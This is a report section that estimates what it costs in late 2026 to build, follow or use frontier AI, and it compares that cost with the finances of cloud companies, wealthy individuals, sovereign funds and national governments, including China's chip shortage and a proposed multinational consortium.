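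## Which companies, states and individuals could afford it?

In late 2026, a newcomer needs about $22.5 billion a year to build frontier AI, with $20 billion going to research compute and $2.5 billion to data and staff. Staying about a year behind the frontier costs a tenth as much, $2.25 billion a year. Once granted access, a user with 500 engineers pays about $13 million for a year of heavy use.

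Almost any large company, university or government can afford the user's price. The obstacle for them is the vetting, where nationality can count against them. Far fewer candidates can afford the other two prices, which will rise if the leaders keep increasing their spending. The table assumes that the leaders' budgets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, as training costs did up to 2023.

| Position | First year | First three years together |
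|---|---|---|
| Building at the frontier | $22.5 billion | $206 billion |
| Following about a year behind | $2.25 billion | $21 billion |
| Admitted user | $13 million | $39 million, if use and prices stay the same |

### The large cloud companies

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they spend a follower's yearly budget every day and a frontier builder's every ten days.

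| Company | Expected capital expenditure in 2026 | $22.5 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 10% |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 11% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 13% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 16% |

These shares slightly understate the cost of building, because most of the $22.5 billion is rent. At the price OpenAI paid in 2025, $20 billion rents about 1.5 gigawatts of computing. Building that much would cost about $58 billion, or four months of Microsoft's capital expenditure.

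The cloud companies have much less spare cash than they did a year ago. In June, Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of these four and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Capital expenditure was growing 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow 23 per cent. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

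Epoch had projected that in 2027 Google and Meta would start spending more cash than they generated, but Fitzgerald reports that both already did so in the third quarter, as did Amazon. Google's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and bought parts for the TPU systems it sells. Amazon's was $42.4 billion over the past year, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

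The companies can still raise money. Alphabet, Google's parent, sold $85 billion of new shares. The Decoder notes that all five companies are profitable and all except Oracle hold large cash reserves.

For Amazon and Microsoft, the main cost of building a frontier model is still the income they would lose by not renting out the chips. Microsoft says customers already want more computing than it can supply. Amazon has so far settled for a model behind the frontier, the open-weight Ergo.

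Forecasts of cloud companies' capital spending also give a clue to how fast the builder's price will rise. Analysts expect this spending to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay roughly level until 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If they are right, the leaders' budgets can't keep growing 2.4-fold a year for long. But analysts have recently guessed much too low, and raised their forecast for 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

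### Other companies with cash

Apple had about $99 billion left after capital expenditure in the year to September 2025, more than four times the builder's price. But in January 2026 it agreed to base its next AI models on Google's Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year.

Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, held about $380 billion in cash and short-term government debt in September 2025. That would cover three years of frontier AI development, even with rising costs, but Berkshire has no AI researchers or AI data centres. Nvidia has the money, the chips and some researchers, but a frontier model of its own would compete with its largest customers' models.

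Few ordinary companies could afford to build AI at the frontier. Volkswagen, one of the world's biggest spenders on research, put about €21 billion into it in 2024, and building at the frontier would take nearly all of that. Following the frontier would take about a tenth of it. Dozens of manufacturers and drug companies could afford to follow, but most can get a better model by renting one.

### Sovereign wealth funds

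Norway's fund, the largest of these state investment funds, holds about $2 trillion. Three years at the frontier would cost it a tenth of its assets. However, it exists to earn steady returns for future Norwegians, and its rules limit it to 10 per cent of the votes in any listed company, so it can buy small stakes in several AI companies but can't run one.

Gulf funds take larger risks and have mostly bought stakes in the leading companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026. A month earlier, it had arranged up to $1.2 billion of financing for its own AI infrastructure (GulfBase, 2026), about half of what a follower spends in one year.

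American export licences have also limited what Humain could spend. Its November 2025 licence covered 35,000 Nvidia chips. At the price OpenAI paid in 2025, the computing power of those chips costs about $1.3 billion a year, less than a follower needs.

### The richest individuals

*Forbes* counted 15 people worth more than $100 billion in March 2025. A fortune of exactly $100 billion would pay for about two years and two months at the frontier at rising prices. In practice it would run out sooner, because most of these fortunes consist of shares in a single company. Selling them quickly would push down the share price, and the seller would owe tax and lose voting power in the company.

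Elon Musk, whose fortune *Forbes* estimated at more than $600 billion in December 2025, could cover the cost himself for three years, but even he built xAI mostly with other people's money. Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta shows why using other people's money is easier. He owns less than 15 per cent of the company, so his share of its $140 billion capital expenditure this year is at most about $21 billion, but his votes let him decide how Meta spends all of it.

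More people could afford to follow the frontier. Anyone able to turn $30 billion of assets into cash could pay for three years. Liang Wenfeng did it for less with DeepSeek, using his hedge fund's profits.

### National governments

The table compares the two building prices with each country's gross domestic product (GDP) and defence budget. The 2025 defence figures come from SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military spending. The GDP figures for Britain, France, Japan and India are International Monetary Fund estimates reported by Upstox. Those for South Korea and Saudi Arabia are derived from SIPRI's figures, and the one for the United Arab Emirates comes from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for United Arab Emirates*.

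| Country | Building, share of GDP | Building, share of defence budget | Following, share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| France | 0.6% | 33% | 3.3% |
| Japan | 0.5% | 36% | 3.6% |
| India | 0.5% | 24% | 2.4% |
| South Korea | 1.2% | 47% | 4.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.8% | 27% | 2.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.1% | No figure | No figure |

Any of these countries could follow, but building a frontier laboratory would be one of its government's largest projects. Britain's government planned to spend £20.4 billion, or about $27 billion, on all research and development in 2025–26, and one frontier laboratory would cost more than four-fifths of that.

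If the price rises 2.4-fold a year, it will reach $130 billion in the third year. In 2025 only the United States, China and Russia spent more than that on defence.

Governments have so far committed much less. India's national AI programme has about $1.25 billion for five years. Japan plans to spend roughly ¥1 trillion over five years on a domestic model, or about $1.3 billion a year. South Korea set aside 10.1 trillion won, about $7 billion, for AI in 2026. South Korea's budget is three times the follower's price, but it covers a wide range of uses, from factory robots to training courses.

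Starting a frontier AI laboratory would cost the United States 2.4 per cent of its defence budget, but the government has little reason to start one when it can regulate the leading laboratories and buy from them.

### Electric power

American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch calculates that 30 gigawatts is about 5 per cent of the United States' average power output in 2024, 2.5 per cent of China's, 25 per cent of Japan's, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's.

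Britain has too little power to host an AI industry as large as America's, but a single newcomer needs far less. On the same basis, 1.5 gigawatts is a little over 1 per cent of Japan's power, 2.5 per cent of France's and 4.5 per cent of Britain's. A company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, with five to six gigawatts, would take about 5 per cent of Japan's power, 9 per cent of France's and a sixth of Britain's.

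France is better placed than you would expect from its 50 per cent, because its net exports of electricity averaged about 10 gigawatts in 2024, enough for several newcomers. Britain is a net importer. A British laboratory could put its data centres abroad, since distance hardly slows a model's answers, but the host country's government could then shut them down.

### China has the money but not the chips

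China has plentiful electricity and could pay the builder's price with about 0.1 per cent of its GDP. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026) reports a $560 billion government plan for information infrastructure, though only part of that will go to AI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly planned to spend about $23 billion on capital projects in 2026.

The shortage is in advanced chips, as one of China's largest AI data centres shows. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied this site in Inner Mongolia, which belongs to Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. To work out how much power the computers can use, they counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat these could remove. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

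The Horinger site in China has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A broad search found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Colossus 2 has 14 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in China today, and the gap between the largest sites may widen. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the record will more than quadruple by early 2028, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow only 1.7-fold. The largest site would then have about 35 times Horinger's capacity.

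Chinese computing also costs more. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. An American data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 servers costs roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent, at Epoch's price of $38 billion a gigawatt.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds a smaller difference. It compares two 400-megawatt sites over three years:

| | United States, Nvidia GB200 | China, Huawei chips |
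|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Electricity and staff | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Usable computing power, in quadrillion operations a second | 248,000 | 128,000 |

On these figures, the American site gets about 30 per cent more computing per dollar. ChinaTalk assumes much lower American hardware prices than Epoch does, and its result depends heavily on this assumption.

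China could pay the extra cost if it could get the chips. ChinaTalk reports that the internet company Tencent cut its capital spending by a quarter because it couldn't get them. By March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. Three months earlier, SpaceXAI alone was using the equivalent of 620,000 H100s. Chinese laboratories also use Nvidia chips, some of them in other countries, so they have more computing power than Huawei's sales suggest.

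Huawei can't easily make more chips because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times between those years. If memory limits how many chips each company can make, Nvidia's output of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be about 100 times Huawei's in 2028.

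Imports could change this much faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and uses the figure to argue against selling them. China's chance of building at the frontier therefore depends largely on American export policy, though its best laboratories are already close behind.

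### Could countries share the cost?

Training a model costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, so countries could share the cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes that "AI bridge powers" do this by pooling their researchers, data and computers. These are countries that have some of each, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

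If Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and India shared the builder's price in proportion to GDP, each would pay less than 0.1 per cent of GDP. Britain would pay about $3.6 billion a year, or 4 per cent of its defence budget, compared with a quarter if it paid alone. But if the price grows 2.4-fold a year, in about two years each country would be paying 0.5 per cent of GDP, the same share that Britain would pay alone today.

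The *Blueprint* underestimates how quickly the cost of a leading cluster is rising. It projects that the chips, servers and networking will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The same equipment for a one-gigawatt data centre already costs about $25 billion. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their figures are rough and cover one cluster, not a year's budget.

### What Europe has actually budgeted

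The *Blueprint* counts on more than €20 billion of EU commitments, most of it for five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. With GB200 chips, the five would need about a gigawatt in total and cost about $38 billion. €20 billion ($23 billion) would cover roughly 60 per cent of that cost.

Much of the €20 billion is private money that the European Commission hopes to attract. Under its 2025 proposal, the EU budget would pay at most about a sixth of a gigafactory's equipment cost, and host countries would pay at least as much as the EU. Private investors will want to rent out the chips, which leaves fewer for a public model.

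Europe's existing public machines are small by comparison. Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, cost about €500 million to build and run. A frontier builder spends as much as 39 times that every year. Scientists in many fields share Jupiter, so no single project can use it full-time.

Europe has paid for large joint projects before. In November 2025, members of the European Space Agency promised €22.1 billion over three years, or about $8.5 billion a year. That is almost four times the follower's price but well under half of the builder's. CERN, the particle physics laboratory that the *Blueprint* cites as a precedent, spends about $1.5 billion a year, which is less than the follower's price.

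### Sharing the cost means sharing the decisions

Parliaments are unlikely to approve billions a year for a project they can't influence, so member countries would have to agree on where to put the data centres, whom to hire, whether armies may use the model and whether to publish its parameters. The *Blueprint* leaves that last choice to the founding members.

If seven governments had to approve every major decision, and each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing in time, all seven would do so less than half the time. Abecassis and colleagues propose avoiding such delays by letting appointed managers act freely under the governments' oversight. That would make the project faster, but each government would have less control over the model it was paying for. Joint projects also spread work among members for political reasons. The European Space Agency, for example, gives each country's companies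 contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays.

There are good reasons to doubt that a shared project would reach the frontier:

- **Speed.** ITER, an international fusion reactor that the *Blueprint* also cites, was meant to start in 2016 and now expects to begin research in 2034. The lead in AI changes hands every few months.
- **Revenue.** A public project would need fresh money from taxpayers every year until it had a model that people would pay for.
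- **Staff.** The *Blueprint* points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that includes people who left long ago and may not want to return.
- **Dependence.** The project is supposed to free its members from American companies, but the *Blueprint* concedes that it would need American chips.

By February 2026 Mistral was about 18 months behind the frontier. The *Blueprint* names it, along with DeepSeek, as a company that came near the frontier cheaply, so that example is also out of date.

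Supporters can reply that the project doesn't have to lead the field. A model that members control would keep working if Washington ordered American companies to cut off foreigners, as it did in June 2026, or if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their models. Shared control would also help, because members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the model from everyone else.

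Governments could afford to share the cost of a model that trails the frontier, but $2.25 billion a year would buy one about a year behind, or perhaps half a year behind with some copying. Anyone can already download a model that is three to eight months behind. The governments would be paying for secure access and for people who know how to build the next model. That may be worth the money to governments that already spend hundreds of billions on defence, but it would not put them in the frontier group.

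| Candidate | Build ($22.5 billion a year) | Follow ($2.25 billion) | Use ($13 million) | What stops those with the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | Already do | Yes | Yes | Money has not kept either in the lead |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Yes | Already do | Yes | They earn more by renting chips to the leaders |
| Apple, Nvidia, Berkshire Hathaway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Renting a model is cheaper, or they lack staff or would compete with customers |
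| Other large companies | Very few | Dozens | Yes | A rented model is better than one they could build |
| Largest sovereign wealth funds | Yes, for several years | Yes | Yes, through companies they own | Investment rules, and export licences in the Gulf |
| Richest individuals | About 15, most for two or three years | Many more | Yes | Their wealth is in shares they would have to sell |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can regulate and buy from the leaders instead |
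| China | Yes | Its companies already do | Rarely, for American models | Too few advanced chips |
| UK, France, Japan, India | Only at a quarter to a third of the defence budget | Yes | Yes, if vetted | Competing public needs, staff, American chips and, in Britain, power |
| South Korea and the Gulf states | Only at more than 1% of GDP | Yes | Yes, if vetted | Small economies and dependence on American chips |
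| Seven middle powers together | Yes, at under 0.1% of GDP each for now | Yes | Yes, if vetted | Slow joint decisions, no revenue and a rising price |
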